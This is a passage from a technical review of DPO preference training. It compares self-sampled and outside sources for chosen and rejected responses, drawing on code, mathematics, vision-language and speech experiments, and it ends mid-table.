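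The student's original answers did best, about a point ahead of the other family's, which matters because all of SODA's training adds only 3 to 5 points. Fresh samples from the student did worse than its original answers, although they should have done better if the aim is to target mistakes the student still makes. The samples from step 200 also did worse than another model's answers.

Chen and colleagues explain that the student's newer answers are no longer reliably worse than the teacher's. SODA rejects the student's answers without judging them, so it rejects good ones too. Chen and colleagues therefore expect the method to suit small students and to become less reliable at around 72 billion parameters.

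Fresh samples can help when a ranking decides which ones to reject. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled several responses from the latest policy and used its implicit reward, with a penalty for length, to pick the best and the worst. Further DPO training on these pairs, mixed with some of the original preference data, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 points for one model and 9.4 for another. However, the chosen responses in the new pairs were also fresh samples.

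### Rejecting a smaller model's mistakes

Cai and colleagues removed the doubt about labels by using code, where unit tests show whether a program is wrong. Their students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They trained each student with SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 problems, then with one epoch of DPO on 24,248 other problems. GPT-4o also wrote the chosen programs, which passed every test, while every rejected program failed at least one. For each student, they varied only whether the rejected programs came from the student itself (before or after SFT) or from a smaller Qwen2.5 model.

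The table gives accuracy on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four sampled answers to each. "More SFT" means SFT on only the chosen programs.

| Student | SFT only | More SFT | Own mistakes, after SFT | Own mistakes, before SFT | Smaller models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.6% | 57.4–58.5% |
| 14B | 60.2% | 60.9% | 58.2% | 59.6% | 61.6–62.6% |
| 32B | 62.9% | 64.5% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 64.7–65.5% |
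| 72B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 65.9% | 66.7–67.5% |

In all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller model, rejected programs from the smaller model beat both kinds of the student's own mistakes by at least 0.8 points. These are not 18 independent tests, because they share four students and eight runs with own mistakes. The smaller models also needed between 0.9% and 50% as much computation to generate the rejected programs.

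DPO with the students' own mistakes as rejected responses made the 7B and 14B students less accurate, and more SFT worked better than this DPO for every student except the largest. These results are consistent with the identity by which pushing down a model's own wrong samples lowers its error rate. The identity covers one small step with fresh samples, and here DPO took about 95 steps with fixed ones.

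The result also holds when the smaller model comes from a different family. For the three largest students, mistakes from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters worked better than the students' own in all nine comparisons. Cai and colleagues then replaced the 14B student's own mistakes in stages with those of the 1B Llama model.

| Share from Llama-1B | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
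| Accuracy | 59.7% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 63.3% |

About half of the gain came with the first quarter of the replacements.

The advantage was smaller on mathematics. The 14B student scored 81.3% and 80.9% on MATH-500 with its own mistakes, 82.0–83.2% with those of smaller Qwen models and 83.9–84.6% with those of Llama models. The 72B student scored 91.8% with both kinds of its own mistakes and 91.5–92.7% with those of smaller models.

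### Reliability and the best answer

The size of the effect on code depends on the accuracy measure. The next table compares two sources of rejected programs for the 14B student. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token.

| Rejected programs | Greedy answer correct | Average sampled answer correct | At least one of four samples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own mistakes, after SFT | 63.3% | 58.2% | 73.7% |
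| 3B model's mistakes | 64.3% | 62.6% | 74.0% |

Rejecting its own mistakes made this student much less reliable when it sampled, but its greedy answers were only slightly worse and it could solve almost as many problems in four attempts. A flatter distribution would have these effects. In the softmax calculation, pushing down a likely option flattens the distribution, while pushing down an unlikely one sharpens it. For every student, the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy is widest when the rejected responses are mistakes the student itself made after SFT. That gap is 2.7 to 5.9 points, compared with 0.7 to 2.8 points when the rejected responses are smaller models' mistakes.

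With greedy decoding, the 72B student scored about the same with its own mistakes (68.0% and 68.3%) as with smaller models' mistakes (68.1–68.6%). The 7B student still scored lower with its own mistakes (58.6% and 58.9%, against 59.8–60.5%), so sharpening probably accounts for much of the advantage but not all of it.

The training measurements also confirm a premise of the argument for using the model's own mistakes, that pairs with unlikely rejected responses come to contribute little to DPO training. After training the 14B student, Cai and colleagues measured the changes in log-probability on 512 fixed pairs. Rejected programs from the 3B model had lost 63 units on average, while those the student wrote after SFT had lost only 16. With the changes in the chosen programs included, a typical pair's weight in the DPO gradient would be about 0.005 for the 3B model's programs and 0.28 for the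 student's. The student nevertheless improved more when the rejected programs came from the 3B model. The chosen programs lost between 6.7 and 10.9 units, depending on the source of the rejected ones, and this loss had almost no correlation with the gain in accuracy.

### Mistakes that share too much with the right answer

Cai and colleagues suggest that a student's own mistakes are often near misses. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the correct program is `max(xs)`. Two wrong programs are `min(xs)` and `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when all the numbers are negative. Describe each program by two features. The first is +1 if the program chooses the maximum and −1 if it chooses the minimum, and the second is 1 if it adds a floor of zero and 0 otherwise. The correct program is then (1, 0), and the wrong ones are (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Subtracting each wrong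 program from the correct one gives (2, 0) and (0, −1). The first pair trains the model to choose the maximum. The second trains it to drop the floor but not to choose the maximum, because both programs already do that, and the push away from the rejected program cancels that part of the push toward the chosen one.

They generalize this with a simplified model of DPO in which the features $\phi(y)$ are the gradients of each response's log-probability at the start of training and stay fixed. Let $u$ be the gradient of task performance, $\hat u$ its direction, and $\bar\phi_0$ the average features of some comparison set of rejected responses. The value of a new source is

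$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u \cdot (\bar\phi_0 - \phi(y^-))\big],$$

which is how much further the first update moves in the useful direction when the new source replaces the old one. If $\tau$ is the sum of all the step sizes, the final gain in performance is at least

$$\tfrac12\,\beta\,\tau\,\lVert u\rVert\,\kappa - E,$$

where $E$ grows with $\tau^2$. The guarantee is therefore only useful for short training, and the experiments don't measure $\kappa$. For a mixture of sources, $\kappa$ is the weighted average of their values. That predicts a straight line in the experiment with Llama-1B, at least for small steps, whereas the measured gains started fast and then slowed.

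### Gibberish, wrong prompts and shuffled code

Cai and colleagues tested what the smaller models' programs contribute by altering them in three ways: replacing them with artificial gibberish of the same length, reassigning them to other prompts, or reassigning them and shuffling their tokens. For the reassigned programs, they renamed the main function to suit the new prompt and checked that the program failed its tests.

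| Student | More SFT | Gibberish | Reassigned and shuffled | Reassigned | Original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 64.5% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

Gibberish rejected responses gave little improvement over SFT on the chosen programs, except with the 7B student. They still worked better than the student's own mistakes for every student but the largest, which is further evidence that those mistakes were harmful and not merely uninformative.

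As rejected responses, programs written for a different problem gave about half of the gain over gibberish for the 72B student and all of it for the 7B student. These programs can't show the student how it might go wrong on the current problem. Shuffled tokens, which don't form a program, kept between 40% and 93% of these programs' benefit. Much of the benefit must therefore come from general features of weak code. The two responses in each pair should also be easy to tell apart by source, but this authorship shortcut didn't stop the students from improving.

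### Choosing rejected answers by likelihood

Smaller models' programs were less likely under the student's reference policy than the student's own programs. Cai and colleagues found that, for each student, sources with less likely programs gave better results, with correlations between likelihood and performance from −0.75 to −0.97. Each correlation is based on only five to eight sources, and much of it comes from the contrast between the student's own mistakes and those of smaller models.

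They therefore varied likelihood within each source. They collected eight candidates per problem from every source and scored each candidate by its log-probability per token under the 14B student's reference policy. They standardized the scores within each set of eight to get $\tilde s$, then drew one candidate from the set with probability proportional to $e^{-\gamma \tilde s}$. A positive $\gamma$ favours unlikely programs, a negative one favours likely programs, and zero gives a random choice. They kept a problem only if the three selected programs all ran, passed the same fraction of tests and differed by at most 32 tokens.

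| Author of rejected programs | Unlikely ones | Random | Likely ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63.3% | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.1% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Student (14B), before SFT | 59.9% | 59.4% | 59.5% |

Unlikely programs beat likely ones for every author. Most of the differences are around half a point, so the consistency is more convincing than any single comparison.

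But likelihood doesn't explain why the student's own mistakes do so badly. The student's unlikely programs and the 3B model's random ones had the same average log-probability, −0.363 per token, but the student's gave 59.9% and the 3B model's gave 62.9%. The 7B model's likely programs, at −0.183, were more likely than any of the three selections from the student and still gave 61.5%. Cai and colleagues also checked gradient strength, final reward margins and changes in likelihood, but none consistently separated smaller models' mistakes from the student's own. Their near-miss explanation is still possible, because one of two equally likely programs can share more with the correct answer than the other.

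### A formula for the ideal rejected response

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, approached the question from the other end and asked which rejected responses would make DPO produce a given target policy $\pi^*$. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference policy. If the rejected ones come from a distribution $\pi_l$, then a pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected appears with frequency $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse pair with frequency $\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The exact minimum of the DPO loss matches the odds between the two, which gives

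$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Setting $\pi = \pi^*$ and solving for $\pi_l$ gives the ideal distribution:

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

The formula starts from the model's own distribution and shifts it towards responses that the target policy should produce less often. Suppose the model is right half the time and the target policy should be right 90% of the time. Then 90% of the rejected responses should be wrong if $\beta = 1$, but only 55% if $\beta = 0.1$, which is close to the 50% in an unselected sample from the model.

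Whether this supports self-sampling depends on where the chosen responses come from. If they come from a teacher with distribution $\mu$ and the target is to match the teacher, the same algebra gives $\pi_l \propto \mu^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal rejected responses would be nearly as good as the teacher's. As with SPIN, exact training with a small $\beta$ would exaggerate a larger difference between chosen and rejected responses, but real training stops long before that point and can use a larger difference.

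Won and colleagues tested the formula on a synthetic problem with a known target. They drew random logits for the reference policy, made the target a sharper or flatter version of it, and sampled the rejected responses from the ideal distribution for $\beta = 1$. DPO came closer to the target than four other preference losses. This confirms the algebra, but they did not vary the source of the rejected responses in their experiments with real language models.

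### The gap between the two responses

The *delta learning hypothesis* of Geng and colleagues makes the source of the rejected response secondary. It holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than its own. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned the direction of the preference rather than the number of headings in the examples. It wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response before training, and 81.1 after DPO that preferred responses with three headings to responses with two. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

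Their main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it with DPO on pairs with a 3B Qwen model's answer as the chosen response and a 1.5B Qwen model's answer as the rejected one raised the average to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. None of the responses in the Qwen pairs came from the model being trained.

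Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* similarly predicts little benefit from making the rejected responses worse once the contrast is sufficient. The code results fit this too, since the 72B student did about equally well with mistakes from models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

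Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than before. This is probably because the rejected answers were much better than anything Tülu wrote, so DPO was making good responses less likely. A rejected response therefore shouldn't be much better than the trained model's own responses, regardless of its source.

The gap also matters in reasoning tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics. A weak 3B model wrote every rejected solution, and models of increasing strength wrote the chosen ones. The size of the gap hardly affected mathematics scores, but scores on code and other sciences rose as the gap widened.

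Lee and colleagues also tested whether the rejected solution has to be wrong. Another model, Nemotron-4B, wrote all the solutions, and they paired them in all four ways: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. All four kinds of pair raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and correct over incorrect raised it the most.

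It is strange that training a model to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones helps. On the first step, the average push from this training is the exact opposite of the push from preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones, so the two can't both help for the same reason. Part of the gain must be noise or an effect that doesn't depend on the labels. One possible effect is sharpening, because Ren found that paired pushes make predictions more peaked even when the sequences are random. This could affect Lee and colleagues' results because they tested their models by sampling.

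They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. When they selected pairs by the gap in a judge model's ratings, the most consistent criterion was whether each step followed from the one before. On difficult problems, training on 5,000 selected pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

### Why did WPO favour likely rejected responses?

*WPO* improved DPO by giving more weight to pairs whose rejected responses the model was likely to generate, whereas Cai and colleagues got better results from unlikely ones.

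Earlier training on teacher answers explains only part of the disagreement. SFT on a teacher's solutions makes a student's remaining mistakes resemble the chosen answers. This can explain why, for all four students, mistakes from after SFT did worse as rejected responses than mistakes from before it, and why resampling hurt SODA. But the mistakes from before SFT also did worse than smaller models' mistakes, and SODA's students did best with their own answers despite three epochs of SFT.

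Checking that every rejected answer is wrong should help self-sampling, because it removes the good samples that SODA rejects by accident. Even with this check, the students' own mistakes did badly as rejected responses. If their wrong programs failed fewer tests than the smaller models' did, the gap from the chosen programs may have been too small to be useful. One could test this by matching rejected programs from different sources on the fraction of tests they pass, which the reselection experiment did only within each source.

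Differences in task and measurement probably explain much of the apparent conflict between SODA and the code results. SODA and WPO used open-ended chat, where there are many good answers and a flatter distribution may do little harm. Chen and colleagues also scored greedy answers, which hide most of the unreliability that using the model's own mistakes as rejected responses caused in the code experiments. A difference of 1 to 2 points remains for the 7B student even with greedy decoding.

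WPO reweights existing pairs, while most of the code experiments replaced the rejected responses with new ones. This difference can't alone explain why the results conflict, because unlikely rejected responses still worked better in the reselection experiment, which is closer to WPO in that it varies likelihood within a single source. But a low weight in WPO also reduces how strongly the model is trained toward the chosen response, which reselection doesn't do.

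The two experiments may also have covered different ranges of likelihood. Even the least likely selection of code had an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per token, whereas the outside rejected solutions in the Baichuan2 experiment started between −1.1 and −1.7. If UltraFeedback's rejected responses are similarly unlikely under the models that WPO trained, both results could be right. The best rejected responses would then lie between the model's own nearly correct responses, which share too much with good answers, and text so unlikely, such as gibberish, that lowering its probability teaches the model almost nothing.

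## Should the chosen responses come from the model itself?

A self-sampled chosen response is easy to reinforce because the model already writes text like it, but this also limits what the model can learn. If the chosen response is the best of $n$ samples, any kind of response is at most $n$ times as common among the chosen responses as in the model's own output. With eight samples per prompt, a solution method that the model uses once in a million attempts appears in at most 8 chosen responses per million prompts. Further rounds of sampling and training can multiply that share again, but only after the method has appeared in a sample. A person or a stronger model can supply the method immediately, but it is then difficult to teach the model a response to which it assigns very little probability.

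### Ranked self-samples

Ranking also can't remove a mistake that all the samples share. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of RLAIF-V, an earlier method for models that answer questions about images. RLAIF-V samples both responses from the model and uses the one with fewer false statements as the chosen response. If both responses mention a vase that isn't in the image, training on the chosen response makes the model more likely to mention it, training on the rejected response makes it less likely to, and the two effects largely cancel.

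Yang and colleagues' own method uses GPT-4V's corrections and ground-truth answers as the chosen responses, and the model's original text as the rejected ones. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, 34.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses contained something false. The rate fell to 16.2% after training with RLAIF-V on 16,000 examples, and to 11.6% after training with Yang and colleagues' method on 4,800. But RLAIF-V had the lower rate on another test, MMHal-Bench (38% against 45%), and its descriptions covered more of the objects in the AMBER images. The methods also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source of the chosen responses.

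A model can write better chosen responses if it gets a better input while writing them. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the model an image together with an enlarged crop of the relevant region, and uses the model's answer as the chosen response. The rejected response is the same model's answer when it sees the image with that region partly erased. DPO then trains the model to prefer the chosen answer when it sees only the original image. The paper calls these pairs on-policy by definition, but the model wrote neither answer from the input it sees in training. The chosen answer could be fairly unlikely without the crop, which is also why it might teach the model something.

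Self-sampled chosen responses can also make a model's output less varied. In the earlier example with four options, suppose that only the 0.60 and 0.08 options are correct. An average step of size 1 towards the model's own correct samples raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.68 to 0.78, but the 0.60 option rises to 0.71 while the 0.08 option falls to 0.07. If an outside source always supplies the 0.08 option as the chosen response, a step of the same size raises that option to 0.26 and lowers the 0.60 option to 0.43. This makes the two correct answers closer to equally common, but the chance of a correct answer rises only to 0.69.

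### How much does the quality of the chosen response matter?

The case for getting chosen responses from a better source is stronger if their quality matters more than that of the rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested whether it does, using Tülu-3-8B-SFT and 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. Each prompt had five responses from other models, which a reward model ranked. The paper varied one side of the pair while keeping the other fixed, and averaged the results of three runs.

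| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 62.1 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 64.8 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 62.5 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 61.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Per point of reward score, changing the chosen response had about five times as much effect.

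The other benchmarks give weaker support. On TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K, pairing "high" chosen responses with the worst rejected ones gave better results than pairing the best chosen responses with "high" rejected ones. On these four tests, a clearly worse rejected response helped more than improving the chosen response from "high" to best.

A second experiment separated the effect of the chosen responses' quality from the effect of the gap between the two responses. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were fixed. Both experiments used only responses from outside the model, so they show that good outside responses help but don't compare them with the model's own.

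The paper also has a theorem that a DPO gradient step leaves a response's probability unchanged if that response, however good, never appears in a comparison. The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio separately. But an unseen response's probability can change even when every response has its own logit, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, and it can change much more when responses share parameters. Training still doesn't directly raise a missing response's probability, so any gain depends on how the model generalizes from other responses.

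### When DPO reduces to SFT

A second theorem covers online training with fixed outside chosen responses and rejected responses that the current policy samples afresh at every step. The proof approximates the pair's weight by a straight line:

$$\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 z, \qquad z = \hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+).$$

With the constant ½ alone, the gradients of the fresh rejected samples average to zero, as on SPIN's first step, and only the upward push on the chosen responses remains. The part of $z$ that depends on the rejected response adds a small KL penalty. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\mu$, the result is approximately

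$$\nabla\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big[-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\log \pi_\theta(y) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen responses. The approximation needs several conditions:

- The rejected responses must be unselected samples from the exact current policy.
- The chosen and rejected responses must be independent, given the prompt.
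- The implicit rewards must stay close together.

The last condition fails once training separates the implicit rewards of the two responses. If the chosen response's implicit reward leads by 3, the true weight is 0.05, but the linear approximation gives −0.25, which would reverse the update. The formula also omits a term that weakens the push on a chosen response as its implicit reward rises. Because of this term, DPO pushes less on responses the model has already learned, while SFT keeps pushing.

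The researchers compared the two methods using the best UltraFeedback responses as the chosen ones. The table also includes their ordinary DPO run, which used the same chosen responses and the worst outside responses as the rejected ones.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | 35.8 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO, own samples rejected | 37.6 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
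| DPO, worst outside responses rejected | 36.5 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 80.4 |

Online DPO and SFT gave similar results, as the theorem predicts, but ordinary DPO did better than both on every test except AlpacaEval 2. Rejected responses therefore helped when a reward model had judged them bad. The theorem explains why they add little when they are unjudged samples from the model itself, but it doesn't show that rejected responses are unimportant in general.

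The same algebra applies to self–outside pairs. Suppose the current policy writes every chosen response, nobody selects among them, and the rejected responses come from a fixed outside distribution $\nu$. Now the chosen side averages to zero, and

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\log \pi_\theta(y) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

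This is SFT in reverse, because it moves the model away from the outside responses and shows it no better answer than the ones it already gives. That can help if the model shares faults with the weaker source. If it doesn't, the update mostly lowers the probability of text that the model would rarely write, which risks squeezing. This fits the results of Yan and colleagues, whose 33B model scored the same overall before and after training on self–outside pairs.

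Self–outside pairs make more sense when a judge decides the order. In another experiment, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* sampled eight responses from the SFT model for 10% of the prompts. According to the published algorithm, the best sample is compared with the original chosen response, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response while the other becomes the rejected one. With high-quality original data, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, though TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. With lower-quality data, AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. The main text conflicts with the algorithm by describing all the new samples as rejected responses, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from self–outside pairs.

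### Does an infinite KL divergence stop DPO from learning outside responses?

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can never learn a chosen response that has almost no probability under the reference policy. If the reference probability goes to zero while the trained policy gives the response some fixed probability, the KL divergence goes to infinity. Zhang and colleagues repeat the argument and call such learning mathematically impossible.

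The mathematics describes a limit that a softmax model never reaches, because the model gives every response a positive probability. If a response has a reference probability of $10^{-60}$ and the trained policy writes it half the time, the KL divergence is about 68, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a penalty of 6.8 units of reward. That is a large penalty for memorizing one exact text, but a model can learn what makes a response good without reproducing it word for word. If descriptions with no false objects have a total reference probability of 5%, raising this to 50% can take a KL divergence of only 0.83, a penalty of 0.08 units.

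The DPO loss also leaves out the KL divergence. Every pair starts with a gradient weight of ½, which contradicts the other half of the argument, that the gradient vanishes. At $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has to gain about 29 units of log-probability before the weight falls to 0.05, assuming that the rejected response doesn't change. A low initial probability therefore doesn't reduce the weight, though DPO can reduce it by making the chosen response more likely.

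However, DPO's loss rewards the model for separating the two responses and doesn't require the chosen one to become likely enough to sample. Suppose a 200-token outside response has an average log-probability of −1.4 per token, while the model's own responses average −0.4. Matching them would mean raising the outside response's total log-probability by 200, but DPO's gradient loses most of its strength after a gain of about 30, or 0.15 per token. In Yan and colleagues' outside–self pairs, the 33B model's chosen responses gained 0.16 per token, which contradicts the claim that DPO can't learn them, but they were still far less likely than the model's own solutions.

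Yang and colleagues tested their claim on 200 responses that GPT-4V had substantially revised. DPO alone hardly changed the average log-probability of these responses. This confirms that DPO can fail to make outside responses more likely, but it doesn't support their explanation. If a chosen response's log-probability hardly changes, its implicit reward stays near zero and can't drive the weight to zero.

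A simpler explanation is that DPO changed the model very little. The learning rate was only 10⁻⁶, and the trained model's KL divergence from the original 7B model, averaged over token positions, was only 0.039. GPT-4V also made as few changes as possible when editing the responses, so the chosen and rejected responses shared many tokens, whose effects on the model largely cancelled.

### SFT on the chosen responses first

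Yang and colleagues solve this with the round of SFT before DPO, which makes the outside answers likely and supplies DPO's reference policy. SFT has no rejected responses to offset the increase in likelihood, and it keeps raising a response's likelihood after the response has gained 30 units.

Using the SFT model as the new reference policy also matters. Suppose SFT raises the log-probability of a chosen response by 50 and leaves the rejected response unchanged. With the original model as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response's implicit reward would be 5 and the pair's weight would be below 0.01. With the SFT model as the reference, the reward is 0 and the weight returns to ½. DPO can then train on the remaining difference between the two responses, and its implicit KL penalty no longer includes the change made by SFT.

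SFT changed the 7B model much more than DPO did, as measured by KL divergence. After SFT, the model's average divergence from the original was 0.276 per token. After DPO, it was 0.371 from the original but only 0.025 from the SFT model. SFT's learning rate was 20 times DPO's, so part of this difference comes from the learning rate rather than the loss functions.

The next table gives hallucination rates with each stage alone and with both. Object HalBench is another test of image descriptions.

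| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

SFT followed by DPO gave the lowest rates in every case. But DPO alone helped a lot, and for the 7B model it did slightly better than SFT alone, even though it hardly raised the probability of the revised answers. It may have worked by making the original mistakes less likely. On AMBER, DPO lowered the 7B model's rate by about 12 points with or without SFT first. It lowered the 13B model's rate by 8.6 points after SFT and 4.3 without it, which is better evidence that SFT made DPO more effective.

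The models trained with both stages also became more cautious. The 7B model's descriptions covered 47.9% of the objects in the AMBER images, down from 51.6% before training. SFT alone had raised this figure to 52.8%, so the drop happened during DPO.

### Expert speech as the chosen response

Making an outside response more likely is useful only if it improves what the model generates. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, from October 2026, found that raising this likelihood often doesn't improve the model's output. It trained two speech generators, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, on outside–self pairs. The chosen response was either a human recording or speech from a stronger generator, Qwen3-TTS, and the rejected one was the model's own speech.

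The table compares DPO with APO-zero, a loss that acts on the chosen and rejected responses separately. Word error rate is the percentage of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong when transcribing the model's output, so lower is better. The change in log-probability is per token and is measured on the expert's speech.

| Student and expert | Error rate before | Error rate, DPO | Log-probability, DPO | Error rate, APO-zero | Log-probability, APO-zero |
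|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87% | 4.59% | −0.348 | 3.73% | +0.083 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87% | 3.27% | −0.318 | 3.32% | +0.152 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50% | 18.12% | −0.685 | 11.78% | +0.138 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50% | 7.54% | −0.033 | 6.73% | +0.235 |

Unlike in Yan and colleagues' experiment, DPO made the expert's speech less likely in all four cases. Yet CosyVoice's output became easier to understand after DPO with synthetic speech. APO-zero made the recordings more likely for GPT-SoVITS, but the model's error rate rose on one test set and fell from 4.27% to 3.83% on another.

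The type of expert mattered more than the change in likelihood. One reason may be that the student has to convert expert speech into its own speech tokens before training. For CosyVoice, the recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility during this conversion, while the Qwen3-TTS speech kept its own. So the label "expert over student" was less reliable for recordings than it seemed.

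The study also tried chosen responses that begin with the expert's speech and continue with the student's. After one epoch on these, it trained the student for a second epoch with the full expert speech as the chosen responses and newly sampled student speech as the rejected ones. With recordings, this method reduced CosyVoice's error rate after DPO from 4.59% to 4.26%, which was still higher than before training. With synthetic speech, it raised the error rate from 3.27% to 4.27%. Most of that increase came in the second epoch, when the student's newer and better samples became the rejected responses.

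The two-stage method seemed to lower the error rate of GPT-SoVITS trained on recordings from 18.12% back to 9.50%. However, the reported results for all four losses match the untrained model's almost to the last digit on three measures, while the same models' results differ from it on the second test set. This could be a mistake in the evaluation.

### Forgetting

Learning new responses can also damage abilities that the training data don't cover. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured this for SFT and reinforcement learning, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering MMLU questions or solving arithmetic puzzles. They tested it on the other two, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets.

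They compared four sources of training responses:

- **Outside:** SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.
- **Self-sampled once:** SFT on the initial model's own correct answers.
- **Self-sampled every epoch:** SFT on correct answers from the latest model.
- **Self-sampled every step:** reinforcement learning.

SFT on outside answers to MMLU questions raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised its MMLU accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. The difference between the two methods was usually smaller for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SFT on MMLU raised its accuracy by 9.4 points and lowered its average on the other tasks by 14.6, while SFT on instruction following led to a loss of only 5.6 points on other tasks.

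SFT on correct answers sampled once from the initial model also caused severe forgetting, although less than outside answers did on the instruction task. In tests with two Qwen models, sampling new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch led to little or no forgetting, and target accuracy matched or exceeded that of SFT on outside answers. This training used no rejected responses, so fresh chosen responses were enough to prevent most of the forgetting.

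Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified policy that has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Training on outside samples stretches the new peak and draws probability away from the old one to cover the target. Training on the policy's own samples moves the new peak and leaves the old one mostly intact. If the policy has only one peak, on-policy training causes slightly more forgetting than off-policy training.

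Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting in SFT on the initial model's answers, but the model learned less of the target task, even with more epochs. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made little difference, so the penalty doesn't explain the advantage of reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues did not test DPO, in which the training signal weakens as the model learns to separate the chosen response from the rejected one, and the rejected response has its own effects. *CapTrack* (2026) measured forgetting after DPO, comparing general training data with legal data. Neither kind consistently caused less forgetting, and the results varied with the model, the training method and the ability tested. Both kinds of data differ from the model's own responses in more than subject matter, so it is still unknown how much forgetting DPO would avoid if the chosen responses came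 from the model itself.

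## How should on-policy and off-policy data be mixed?

A model's own samples contain the mistakes it currently makes, while outside responses can contain good answers that it would rarely find. Many training recipes therefore use both, which can be combined within each pair, across the pairs of one dataset, or over time. The table shows these options for the same four prompts.

| Prompt | Within pairs | Between pairs | Over time, round 1 | Over time, round 2 |
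|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two fractions | Self–outside | Self–self | Outside–outside | Self–self |
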